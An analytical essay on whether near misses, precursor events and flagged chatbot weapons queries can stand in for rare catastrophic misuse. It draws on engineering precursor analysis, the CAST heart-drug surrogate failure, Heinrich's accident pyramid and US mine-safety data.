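# Near Misses and Precursor Attempts as Proxies for Rare Catastrophic Misuse

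## Near misses, precursors and what it takes to stand in for a catastrophe

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to kill very many people or do comparable, irreversible harm. Governments, researchers and AI companies want to know how likely it is, whether it is becoming more likely and which safeguards work. We can estimate most risks by counting past events. Insurers, for example, use the number of houses that burned last year to estimate how many will burn next year. This is hard to do for catastrophic misuse because there are so few cases. Terrorists and lone individuals have sought chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a few have used them, but the historical record contains almost no such attacks that killed thousands.

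Events that fall short of catastrophe are common. Companies that run AI chatbots record many questions about weapons, police break up plots, and people who seek dangerous materials give up or get caught in stings. Analysts therefore use such events as a proxy, meaning something they measure in place of something they cannot observe often enough. But a company may have a long log of weapons-related questions and no mass-casualty attack to compare it with. How much anyone can learn from the log about such an attack depends on facts outside the log: who was asking, what they meant to do, what they already knew, and what else stood in their way.

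Engineers had to deal with plentiful small events and scarce disasters long before AI developers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Hazards, precursors, near misses and incidents

In 2003 a committee of the US National Academy of Engineering brought together people from the aerospace, aviation, chemical, health care and nuclear industries to compare how they learn from events that stop short of an accident. Its report, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), deliberately defines "precursor" broadly, as any condition, event or sequence that precedes and leads up to an accident. Some organisations, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reserve the word for events above a set severity. A threshold of this kind might include only the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two.

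The committee pointed out that a high threshold leads people to leave out events that mattered, especially kinds nobody had foreseen, while a low one swamps the system with false alarms until staff stop trusting it. It added that a precise definition may be out of reach for a technology that is new or has not been analysed quantitatively. Misuse of AI fits that description fairly well, so the wide definition is safer here. Under it, a precursor is any event or condition that completes part of a path to catastrophe, whether or not it came close.

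A near miss is an event that came close to causing the harm in question, or at least could have caused it, but did not. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), an appendix to the same volume, asked the workshop's participants not to use "near miss" and "precursor" interchangeably. It defined a near miss as an especially severe precursor, an almost complete chain of events in which one more event would have produced the accident. Other parts of the volume use the term more loosely. The committee's summary applies it to any fragment of an accident scenario that people can observe by itself, and Michal Tamuz's chapter applies it to harmless events that could have done harm under slightly different circumstances. What counts under Tamuz's usage depends on how much difference "slightly" allows. Calling something a near miss is a claim about what would have happened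 otherwise, which nobody observes directly.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) ordered the terms "hazard", "situation" and "incident" by how far a risk from an AI system has materialised. A hazard is a condition of the system itself, and it becomes a situation once the system meets an outside environment. An incident is an event that did harm or could have done so, which means that they count near misses as incidents. A chatbot that can give real help with a weapon to anyone who gets round its safeguards is a hazard even while it is still in a laboratory. Releasing it to the public creates a situation. If a user then gets that help and starts work on the weapon, but the police intervene, that is an incident. Wei and Heim noted that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and they did not claim that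 their own was ready for practical use.

Misuse also needs to be distinguished from harm by design. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) defines misuse as cases where the user intends harm and the developer does not. She concedes that outsiders often cannot tell the two apart because they cannot see which model underlies a harmful system.

### A threat without means, and a weapon without a user

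Two invented cases show how these labels come apart.

William Corcoran, a nuclear safety consultant, explained "precursor" in two ways in the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), and treated the second as following from the first. In the first, a precursor has some but not all of the ingredients of something worse. In the second, it would have led to serious harm if a small set of behaviours or conditions had been slightly different. Suppose a man with no training, bacteria, contacts or plan writes to a newspaper that he will release plague in a subway. His letter meets the first definition, because intent is an ingredient, but not the second, because nearly everything would have had to be different. It is certainly not a near miss in the sense of being one event short of catastrophe. Yet such letters may well be entered in a database of threats, and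 a rise in their number may well be charted.

Suppose that a group builds a weapon that would have worked, keeps it for a month, and destroys it because the members lose their nerve. This is as near as a near miss can be by the test of one more event, since only the decision to use the weapon was missing. Terrorism researchers would class it as a failed plot, which collapses through the plotters' own errors, lack of skill or loss of will, rather than a foiled plot, which somebody else stops. During that month the weapon was also a hazard in something like Wei and Heim's sense, a standing condition that needed only exposure to the world. If nobody talks, there will be no record of the working weapon and it will never be counted, although the empty threat may be counted many times.

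(The second case also shows why it is a mistake to measure closeness by the number of steps left. If three steps remain and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting through all three is about 73 per cent. If one step remains and the group would take it only one time in a hundred, the chance is 1 per cent. The probability that a given precursor would have gone on to catastrophe is its chance of passage, and it depends on the whole remaining path, including the will to follow it.)

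A student, a novelist, a safety tester and a would-be killer may all ask a chatbot the same weapons-related question. The question is a precursor only if the person asking is on a path towards an attack, so an unknown share of the weapons-related questions in a company's log are precursors.

### Four jobs for a proxy

People who say that near misses are informative may mean different things. A proxy might be used to estimate the level of risk, such as how many catastrophes to expect in a decade, or to track whether the risk is rising or falling, whatever its level. It might also be used to detect a particular attack while there is time to stop it, or to learn how barriers fail. A barrier is anything that can stop an attack or accident from going further, such as lack of skill, a control on materials or the police.

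The National Academy committee, drawing on earlier work by Tjerk van der Schaaf and colleagues, listed three benefits of studying precursors, which only partly overlap with this list. Modelling is learning what can go wrong, for instance when a precursor exposes a failure nobody knew was possible. Monitoring is following the trend. Mindfulness is keeping an organisation alert during the long stretches when nothing terrible happens, which is a real benefit but doesn't involve measurement. The committee addressed the level of risk separately, through probabilistic risk analysis, which breaks a complex system into parts and works out the sequences of failure that could lead to disaster. An analyst can use such a model to estimate the probability that each type of precursor leads to an accident of a given severity.

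A signal can be excellent for one of these purposes and useless for another. A full account of a single foiled plot, with the plotters' notes and the trial testimony, can show in detail which barrier held and why. It can't be used to estimate a rate, because it is one case and nobody knows how many like it went unseen. A tip that a named person has bought a suspicious combination of materials warrants immediate action but adds almost nothing to a trend line. Monthly counts of flagged chatbot questions might track a trend, under conditions that need spelling out, but they can't identify which of the people asking are dangerous.

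Wei and Heim looked at reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few serve both safety learning and accountability for past harms, because the two aims favour opposite designs. People will not voluntarily report their mistakes to an agency that may fine them for it. A reporting scheme may be good for teaching because it promises leniency, but those promises make it a poor tool for enforcement. Changing the promises will also change the number of reports, even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

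### The argument for proxies, in four premises

One argument for using precursors is that they are far more common than accidents, so in principle they reduce the uncertainty about how often accidents will happen. The committee also noted that precursor data can reveal when a risk model wrongly assumes that two failures are independent, because precursors involving both failures will occur more often than the model predicts.

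To get from "we have many precursors" to a conclusion about catastrophe, though, takes four premises.

1. Shared causes: what produces the small events also produces the large ones.
2. A known chance of passage: analysts know, at least roughly, how probable it is that a precursor of this type goes all the way.
3. A faithful count: the record contains most of the precursors that occur, or a known share of them, and not too much else.
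4. A stable relation: the link between the count and the catastrophe survives when defenders or attackers change what they do.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Let K be the number of events on record in a year, g the share of them that are genuine precursors, d the detection rate (the share of genuine precursors that somebody notices and records), and p the average chance of passage. Then gK of the recorded events are genuine, gK/d genuine precursors actually occurred, and the expected number of catastrophes in the year is

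gKp/d.

In a hypothetical example, one year's record holds 1,000 flagged events, a tenth of them genuine, and only one in five real precursors is detected. That makes 500 real precursors a year. If one in 100,000 precursors leads to a catastrophe, we should expect a catastrophe every 200 years. If one in 1,000 does, we should expect one every two years. The record is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot find out which rate is right by counting more carefully.

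Estimating a trend requires different assumptions. If gp/d stays constant, the expected number of catastrophes doubles when K doubles, and the analyst doesn't need to know g, p or d individually. But assuming a constant gp/d is often no less demanding than knowing the values, because the events that change K (a new safeguard, a burst of publicity, a better detector) tend to change the other quantities as well.

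| Job | Shared causes | Known chance of passage | Faithful count | Stable relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the level of risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, with known rates of error | Yes, once the estimate covers another period or place |
| Follow the trend | Yes | No, if it stays constant | A constant bias does no harm | Yes |
| Warn of a particular attack | Yes, for this type of signal | A rough idea for the case at hand | Few misses and few false alarms | Yes, since attackers may learn what sets off the alarm |
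| Teach how barriers fail | Only for the barrier in question | No | No | Only for as long as the lesson has to last |

Near misses and precursors have to meet the fewest requirements when they are used to draw lessons about safeguards. A single event can show that a safeguard does not work, and the committee stressed that one hidden flaw can make a technology much less safe than everyone believed. But the lesson applies to a catastrophic attack only if that attack would have to get past the same safeguard.

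Evidence for shared causes is easy to find and easy to overrate. The committee pointed to the Concorde crash, the London Paddington train crash and the explosion at the Morton Salt chemical plant. Near misses preceded all three, and some of the events in those near misses recurred in the disaster. But this evidence starts from disasters and looks backwards. It supports the claim that disasters tend to have near misses behind them. A forecaster needs the converse, how often a near miss has a disaster ahead of it, and for that one would have to know about all the near misses that led nowhere. The committee itself warned of hindsight bias, the habit of thinking after an accident that anyone watching should have seen it coming. (Safety writers have long fought over whether minor and major accidents share causes, mostly in connection with fixed ratios between near misses, injuries and deaths.)

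Incident counts are far more complete in some fields than in others. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that reporting systems run by the US Federal Aviation Administration capture 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Bird strikes tend to leave traces, and there is no perpetrator trying to hide them. At that detection rate, an analyst can correct for the missing 9 per cent.

Records of AI incidents fall far short of this. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that began in November 2020, held more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses when Hoffmann wrote, 279 of them added since the start of 2025. Hoffmann warns that because the database relies on journalists, its mix of incidents may not match the real one, since the press favours striking events and subjects already under debate. She suspects that less spectacular harms are underrepresented compared with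 misuse. The 279 additions may therefore reflect more harm, or more reporters covering the subject. A developer's own logs don't depend on the press, but they are biased by what the developer's detector catches.

The premise people most often leave unstated is that the relation between the proxy and the outcome is stable. Doctors learned how important this premise is from a case in which the others looked sound.

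### Why a correlation is not enough

Clinical trials face a milder version of the same problem. Investigators want to know whether a treatment keeps people alive, but deaths come slowly, so measuring survival takes many patients and many years. They can instead measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, tumour size or irregular heartbeats.

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes as a common misconception the idea that a measure can stand in for an outcome because the two are correlated. Statisticians still repeat the paper's line, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." A correlation means that patients with a worse reading tend to do worse, but investigators need to know whether a treatment that improves the reading also helps the patient.

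The biostatistician Ross Prentice had already turned this into a formal standard. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed to call a measurement a surrogate only if a test for a difference between treatments on that measurement is also a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. He then gave conditions under which this holds. In words:

- The surrogate must be informative about the outcome. Patients' risk of death has to vary with their surrogate history.
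- The surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate history, the death rate must be the same whichever treatment they received.
- A treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out exactly, leaving average risk where it was. Prentice thought that investigators could usually take this for granted, though they should be ready to justify it.

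The death rate in each group of a trial is the average risk of death across its patients' surrogate histories. If treatment affects risk only through those histories, two treatments that produce the same mix of histories must produce the same death rate. Any difference in deaths must therefore first appear as a difference in the surrogate. This condition, called capture, rules out any effect of treatment on death that bypasses the surrogate. Fleming and DeMets observed that checking whether a measurement correlates with death is usually easy, but checking whether it captures a treatment's net effect is not.

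Whether a measurement works as a surrogate therefore depends on the intervention being studied. Prentice gave the example of blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when investigators compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably would not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories might stand in for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but would be no use for comparing preventive medicines.

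His longest example is breast cancer screening, where investigators might want to count diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that a woman with the diagnosis faces the same risk whether or not she was screened. The same conflict arises in deciding what counts as a serious plot or a dangerous question. A narrow definition misses some of the risk, while a broad one includes cases that differ so much in danger that a safeguard can change the mix of cases without changing their number.

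Later writers value the standard but seldom apply it. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of eye measurements as stand-ins for brain disease, considers complete capture a very high and probably unrealistic bar. That seems right. A proxy for catastrophic misuse will not meet the criteria, so it makes sense to treat them as a list of ways such a proxy can be wrong.

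### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. Some heart attack survivors have extra beats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets report that this ventricular arrhythmia was associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications, particularly sudden death. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed it effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias before any trial had shown whether suppression prevented deaths. Eventually, more than 200,000 people a year took these drugs in the United States.

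The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the assumption. Twenty-seven clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The patients had survived a heart attack, had six or more premature ventricular beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. In an open first phase, doctors looked for a drug and dose that worked for each patient. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and one of the drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75 per cent), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Investigators then randomly assigned only these patients to the active drug or a placebo, and neither doctors nor patients knew which.

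This design gave the surrogate every chance. Everybody in the comparison had already shown exactly the response that doctors were hoping for.

After an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 and 22, a relative risk of 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Testing of moricizine continued until August 1991, when that part was also stopped because of excess deaths.

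The drugs had suppressed the warning sign, and more patients died.

The final analysis also compared nonfatal events, including fainting, runs of rapid heartbeat and repeat heart attacks, and found them equally common in both groups. Someone who monitored only these near misses, on the theory that deaths arise from a broad base of such events, would have concluded that the drugs made no difference.

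In Prentice's terms, the arrhythmia was informative about death but did not capture the drugs' effect on it. The drugs affected the risk of death through some mechanism other than the extra beats, and the investigators could not identify it. Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) showed that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

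### From drugs to safeguards

Fleming and DeMets described four ways a surrogate can fail, and each has a plausible counterpart in misuse. First, the surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome. This would be the case if most people who ask a chatbot about nerve agents were asking because they had just watched a film. Second, the disease may lead to the outcome through several paths, and the treatment may block only the one that runs through the surrogate. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses weapons questions does not stop a plotter who relies on a trained accomplice. Third, the treatment may work through a path that does not affect the surrogate. Tighter control of materials could prevent attacks without changing the number of questions, and an evaluator who tracked only questions would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed. Fourth, the treatment may have effects unrelated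 to its intended mechanism. This probably happened with the heart drugs, and Fleming and DeMets considered it the most important of the four.

Their survey of cholesterol treatments shows how large the last effect can be. Across 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones, drugs and other treatments, cholesterol fell by 10 per cent on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 per cent, as intended, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, leaving overall mortality 1 per cent higher. In a later Scandinavian trial, a newer drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent. That trial used the same surrogate for broadly the same disease as the earlier ones and differed only in the treatment.

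For misuse, the treatment is whatever defenders do, such as adding a filter, passing a law or changing a police tactic. Suppose that a developer starts banning accounts that ask about weapons, and flagged questions fall by half. Under Prentice's capture condition, someone who knew the number of flagged questions would learn nothing more about the risk of attack from hearing that the ban was in force. This is unlikely to hold, because the ban may have scared off curious users and sent determined ones to a model that nobody monitors. In that case, 500 flagged questions after the ban would indicate a different level of danger from 500 before it. The ban may still have been a good idea, but the fall in questions is little or no evidence that it was.

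Precursor counts are in one respect a less reliable proxy for catastrophe in misuse than in medicine. Counting irregular heartbeats does not change how often they occur, but people who plan attacks may find out what defenders monitor and deliberately avoid doing it, which can break the relation between the count and catastrophe.

The other, more important difference is that doctors could count deaths, which is how they discovered their mistake. A comparison of two randomly assigned groups, with 89 deaths between them, overturned a belief that had put hundreds of thousands of people on the drugs. Prentice suggested that investigators might test a candidate surrogate on data containing both the surrogate and the true outcome. No such data exist for catastrophic misuse, and if they did, the proxy would be unnecessary. An analyst can check a proxy against smaller attacks, which happen often enough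 to allow a comparison, but a proxy that predicts small attacks is a guide to very large ones only if both have the same causes.

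## The accident pyramid and whether small and large accidents share causes

Industrial safety has relied longer than any other field on the assumption that small and large events share causes, which safety writers call the common-cause hypothesis. The assumption owes most of its influence to H. W. Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers drew these numbers as a pyramid, with the 300 at the base and the one at the top, and concluded that a company that eliminates its small accidents will eliminate its large ones too.

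If the same held for attacks, anyone with a good count of minor plots could infer a lot about major ones. Workplace accidents are a good test of the idea because enough people die at work for researchers to compare deaths with less serious events.

### Where the numbers came from

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his files are lost. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes asking Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, whether he had found the original research. Petersen had worked entirely from the earlier editions.

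Those four editions came out between 1931 and 1959, and Heinrich kept changing his account without explaining why. In the first, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were merely "similar" and of the same kind, and in the third they also involved the same person. The first three editions mention only an "interesting and absorbing study" as the source of the ratio. The fourth, 28 years after the first, gives the study a size of over 5,000 cases. (The 75,000 files that people sometimes cite belong to a different claim of Heinrich's, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88 per cent of accidents.)

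Manuele points out that firms rarely kept written records of accidents in which nobody was hurt. Heinrich would have needed more than 4,500 of these records, and Manuele doubts that such a database ever existed. Rebbitt (2014) is more cautious, saying in *Pyramid Power* that nobody has been able to verify the findings or categorically refute them. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety consultant Judith Erickson calls Heinrich a pioneer but thinks it "questionable" to describe his work as research.

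Heinrich's definitions matter more here than his missing files. He defined a major injury as any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, and a minor injury as a scratch or bruise that needed first aid. He said that most of his major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. The top of the original pyramid therefore represents injuries that needed more than first aid, although many people who have used the pyramid since have assumed that it represents deaths.

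Later researchers produced their own pyramids. In the 1960s Frank Bird and George Germain proposed a ratio of one major injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 events that did no harm. In 1972 Fletcher studied 50 plants belonging to one multinational company and found 19 minor injuries and 175 near misses or cases of damage for each major injury. In 1975 Tye used reports from 2,000 enterprises and found 3 minor injuries, 50 first-aid cases, 80 cases of damage and 400 events without injury for each event in his top category.

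### Small events outnumber large ones, but in no fixed ratio

The accident pyramid combines three separate claims: small events outnumber large ones, the ratio between them is fixed, and reducing the number of small events reduces the number of large ones in proportion. People tend to accept or reject all three together.

Hardly anyone disputes that small events are more common than large ones. This is the least useful of the claims, because small events could be more common even if they had nothing to do with large ones, just as paper cuts are more common than plane crashes.

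The ratio, however, varies a great deal. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published national estimates for 1990 and updated them in *The cost to Britain of workplace accidents and work-related ill health* (1999). Rebbitt compares the two sets of estimates. For every death, there were 280 major injuries and 1,975 minor ones (those causing three or fewer days off work) in 1990, and 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones in 1995/96. Minor injuries per death rose by 39 per cent in about five years, while major injuries per death fell by 26 per cent.

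The differences between workplaces are larger still. For each injury serious enough to report to the regulator, Rebbitt lists 126 accidents without injury in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. Using the oil production ratio to predict reportable injuries in construction would overestimate them by a factor of 28. Rebbitt presents these as ratios for whole industries, but they appear to come from studies of five individual workplaces, which The Herald described when the HSE published the studies. The five included one building site, one North Sea platform and one hospital. None had a death or a catastrophic loss during the study, so their figures cannot show how many near misses occur for each death.

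The type of task explains some of the variation. A 1991 study of confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, presumably because people who collapse in bad air rarely escape with a minor injury. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. Heinrich's ratio would give him ten chances in eleven of being unhurt, which is implausible for a fall from that height.

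### Whether fewer small accidents mean fewer deaths

National figures from the United States contradict the claim that matters most to safety managers, that cutting small accidents cuts large ones in proportion. In *A New Paradigm for Fatality Prevention*, Krause used data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to show that nonfatal injuries fell by 51 per cent between 1993 and 2007, while fatal ones fell by 24 per cent. That left about a third fewer nonfatal injuries for each death. Manuele reports a similar pattern in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims worth more than $50,000 fell about a fifth as much as those worth less than $2,000.

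Some comparisons show the opposite of what the pyramid predicts. Rebbitt cites work by Mendeloff and Burns, who found that in construction, US states with low injury rates tended to have high death rates. One likely explanation is that employers in some states fail to report many injuries.

Deaths still fell by a quarter, so these figures are consistent with a weaker claim, that fewer small accidents go with somewhat fewer deaths. The figures also can't show why the two rates diverged, since national rates change with the kinds of work people do as well as with how safely they do it.

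Clients of Thomas Krause's safety consultancy, Behavioral Science Technology, had noticed the same pattern in their own records, and seven companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and Maersk, sponsored a study of it. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, concludes that the pyramid is useful for description but not for prediction, because about 80 per cent of the less serious injuries had little potential to become serious ones. Martin and Black, in *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, describe a study so similar in design and results that the two should probably count as a single piece of evidence. Their reviewers read accounts of 571 cases and asked whether each could "reasonably and realistically" have killed or permanently harmed someone if it happened again. On average 21 per cent could have, ranging from 10 per cent at one company to 36 per cent at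 another.

This would explain how injuries can fall much faster than deaths. Suppose a company has 1,000 reported injuries a year, of which 210 could have been fatal. It runs a campaign on lifting technique and tidy floors, which halves the other 790. Total injuries fall by almost 40 per cent, but the expected number of deaths does not change.

Martin and Black also claim that serious and minor accidents have different kinds of causes. They compared 55 cases that had killed or maimed someone, or could have, with 35 that could not have. They traced 42 per cent of the serious cases, and none of the minor ones, to breakdowns in lifesaving policies and programmes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference in causes is partly a result of how reviewers sorted the cases. A reviewer will often judge that an accident could have killed someone because it involved a height, a vehicle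 or a confined space. Lifesaving rules cover those same hazards, but not the causes of minor injuries such as back strains.

They also trained a statistical model to sort 457 cases into the two groups, and it was right 78 per cent of the time. But 319 of the cases belonged to the serious group, so calling every case serious would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Their finding that most minor injuries could never have killed is believable, but it does not cover catastrophes, because they wanted to understand single deaths and left out fires, explosions and other events that killed several people at once.

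### The mine-safety study

Most of these figures combine whole industries or countries, so they count minor injuries from safe workplaces together with deaths from dangerous ones. A better test is whether a workplace that has more small events one year is more likely to have a death the next. Yorio and Moore (2018) ran this test on American mines in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, and their results are the best evidence for the pyramid.

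The data are unusually good, because US mines must report certain events even when nobody is hurt, including roof falls, fires, explosions and entrapments. Yorio and Moore, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, studied 27,446 mines active for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a given year. For each kind of lesser event, they estimated an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of a fatal year multiply with each additional event in the year before. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. They first tested each kind of event alone, then all four together while adjusting for hours worked at the mine.

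| Event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Taken alone, every kind of event predicts deaths. But large mines have more events of every kind and more deaths, and most of the association disappears after the adjustment. The two middle rows, which hold 86 per cent of all the events, then show no statistically significant association with deaths. Disabling injuries still predict deaths (95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.05 to 1.82), and so do events without injury (1.01 to 1.03). At 2 per cent per event, ten extra events without injury would go with odds of a death about 22 per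 cent higher.

Near misses predicted deaths, although ordinary injuries did not. This may be because the regulator's list leaves out trivial events. About three quarters of the near misses were falls of roof or rock face, and Yorio and Moore note that these could easily have killed someone in slightly different circumstances. Another possible explanation is that a count of roof falls partly indicates which mines are underground. Nearly half the mines dug sand and gravel, usually in the open with no roof to fall, and the model adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine.

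Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio. They calculated that about 83 near misses have the same effect on the probability of a death as one disabling injury, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply, so about 25 near misses would be enough, or about 16 with the adjusted figures.

The shape of the pyramid also depended on how Yorio and Moore graded injuries. In the unadjusted results, injuries that led to lost working days predicted deaths less well than injuries that didn't, the opposite of the expected pattern. The expected pattern appeared when they regrouped the mines by total days lost. Even after adjustment for hours, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and those that lost fewer showed no clear difference. But Yorio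 and Moore had tried various groupings before choosing these, and trying more groupings makes it easier to find one that gives a neat result.

They conclude that a mine that reduces its small events should expect fewer deaths, by an unknown proportion. That goes beyond their data, because they compared mines that had more or fewer events and did not test what happens when a mine tries to reduce its count. Similarly, a link between extra heartbeats and death did not show that suppressing the heartbeats would save lives. They also did not test whether the small events and the deaths had the same causes. If a badly run mine neglects both its roof supports and its trucks, roof falls could predict deaths from truck accidents without causing them.

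Yorio and Moore's results are also hard to apply to catastrophes because they bear on whether anyone dies at a mine, but not on how many people die. To keep a single disaster from distorting the results, Yorio and Moore treated every year with one or more deaths alike. The explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in April 2010, within the period they studied. Under this rule, it would count the same as an accident that killed one miner.

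### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

*Accidents just happen?* (Krause, 2011) lists disasters that followed years in which the rate of recordable injuries was low or improving. They include the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the April 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. The paper also quotes a 2006 speech by John Mogford, then a senior BP executive for safety and operations, who warned other companies not to "get seduced by personal accident measures". Mogford said these measures had their place but did not warn of incidents like the one at Texas City.

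Slips, strains and cuts make up much of an injury rate, and a refinery can reduce them with handrails, gloves and lifting courses, but these measures don't affect the pressure in a vessel. In Krause's example, an explosion happens only if a pipe leaks, its contents are flammable, nobody reports the leak, no inspection finds it, and the leak reaches something that ignites it. If maintenance at a plant is getting worse, leaks may increase every year while the injury rate keeps falling, because a leak that doesn't catch fire may not hurt anyone.

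The two disasters are limited evidence because Krause gives no injury figures for either site and his list contains only disasters. They show that a site with a good injury record can still be seriously dangerous, but not that a good record is a sign of danger.

The common-cause hypothesis may still hold for some kinds of small event. Krause thinks it very unlikely that a plant explodes the first time a pipe leaks, so there should usually have been many earlier leaks to count. If there is a pyramid with explosions at the top, its base consists of leaks and process failures, not minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

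Krause also thinks it would be a serious mistake to ignore frequent minor injuries. He argues that a workplace that keeps producing them has problems of management and culture that will eventually cause something worse. Small and large accidents could then share these underlying causes even when their immediate causes are quite different. On this view, a low rate of minor injuries is still little reassurance about serious accidents, because the immediate causes of those may be absent from the minor injury record.

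### Counting only what could have killed

Krause, Martin and Black propose counting only the small events that could have killed or permanently harmed someone, which safety professionals call the serious-injury-and-fatality approach. Krause points out that someone who bumps into a desk and someone who falls from a height may both end up with a minor cut, but only the fall is a precursor. Although Manuele calls the claim of identical causes a myth, he accepts a version of this approach, allowing that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a source of high energy, such as a moving vehicle or live electricity.

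This seems clearly better than counting everything, but it makes the count depend on somebody's opinion of what could have happened. In one paper Krause requires a "high probability" of serious injury if the event were repeated. In another, a dangerous situation qualifies if it "could reasonably" end in one, and Martin and Black's definition says that it *will* if allowed to continue. If one reviewer draws the line at one chance in two and another at one in 500, the same log will give them very different totals. (Engineers can sometimes calculate that chance instead of guessing it.)

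Martin and Black report that their reviewers agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time. That shows people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule identifies the events that lead to deaths. The reviewers also worked from accounts that ranged from a few sentences to several pages, and the shorter ones required more guesswork. IET's *the cost to industry of accidents and ill health* mentions a study in which nearly 10 per cent of recorded accidents could have led to deaths, multiple injuries or catastrophic loss, about half of Martin and Black's average. The workplaces may have differed that much, or the reviewers may have used different standards.

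The other drawback of requiring events to resemble the disaster more closely is that there are fewer of them to count. Suppose that a site records 100 injuries a year and that 21 of them could have killed. Chance alone will typically move a count of 100 by about 10 from year to year, and a count of 21 by between 4 and 5. If the site becomes a quarter safer, the larger count falls by 25, which managers may well notice, but the smaller one falls by only about 5, which is close to its ordinary yearly variation. At the lower estimate of 10 per cent, there would be only ten events to count.

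### When somebody chooses the harm

In most accidents, nobody decides how bad the result will be. A worker who trips may bruise an elbow or die, depending on how far he falls and what he lands on. The best reason to believe that small and large accidents share causes is that the same trip can lead to either.

An attacker decides how much harm to aim for, then looks for a weapon, a target and perhaps helpers to match. A man who poisons a relative was not trying to poison a city, so a doubling of such murders would not by itself be a reason to expect more attempts at mass killing. The people involved may want different things and need different skills. Someone can hurt a few people with items from a shop, while a weapon that kills thousands usually takes expertise, money and time. A rise in small, crude attacks could therefore widen the base of the pyramid without affecting the top.

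Small and large attacks more plausibly share a cause in weak defences than in the attackers' motives. If a supplier sells a dangerous material without checking who is buying, both someone planning a small poisoning and a group planning a much larger attack can get it. Similarly, bad management at a factory can cause both minor cuts and explosions.

An analyst could also adapt the serious-injury-and-fatality approach by counting only cases in which somebody tried to kill a great many people and had some prospect of succeeding, rather than every attack or threat. An attempt at mass killing that injured three people would count, like the fall from a height that ended in a cut. An attack meant to injure only three people would not. Intent is harder to establish than the height of a scaffold, because the analyst has to infer it from what plotters said, wrote and bought, and plotters boast, fantasise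 and lie.

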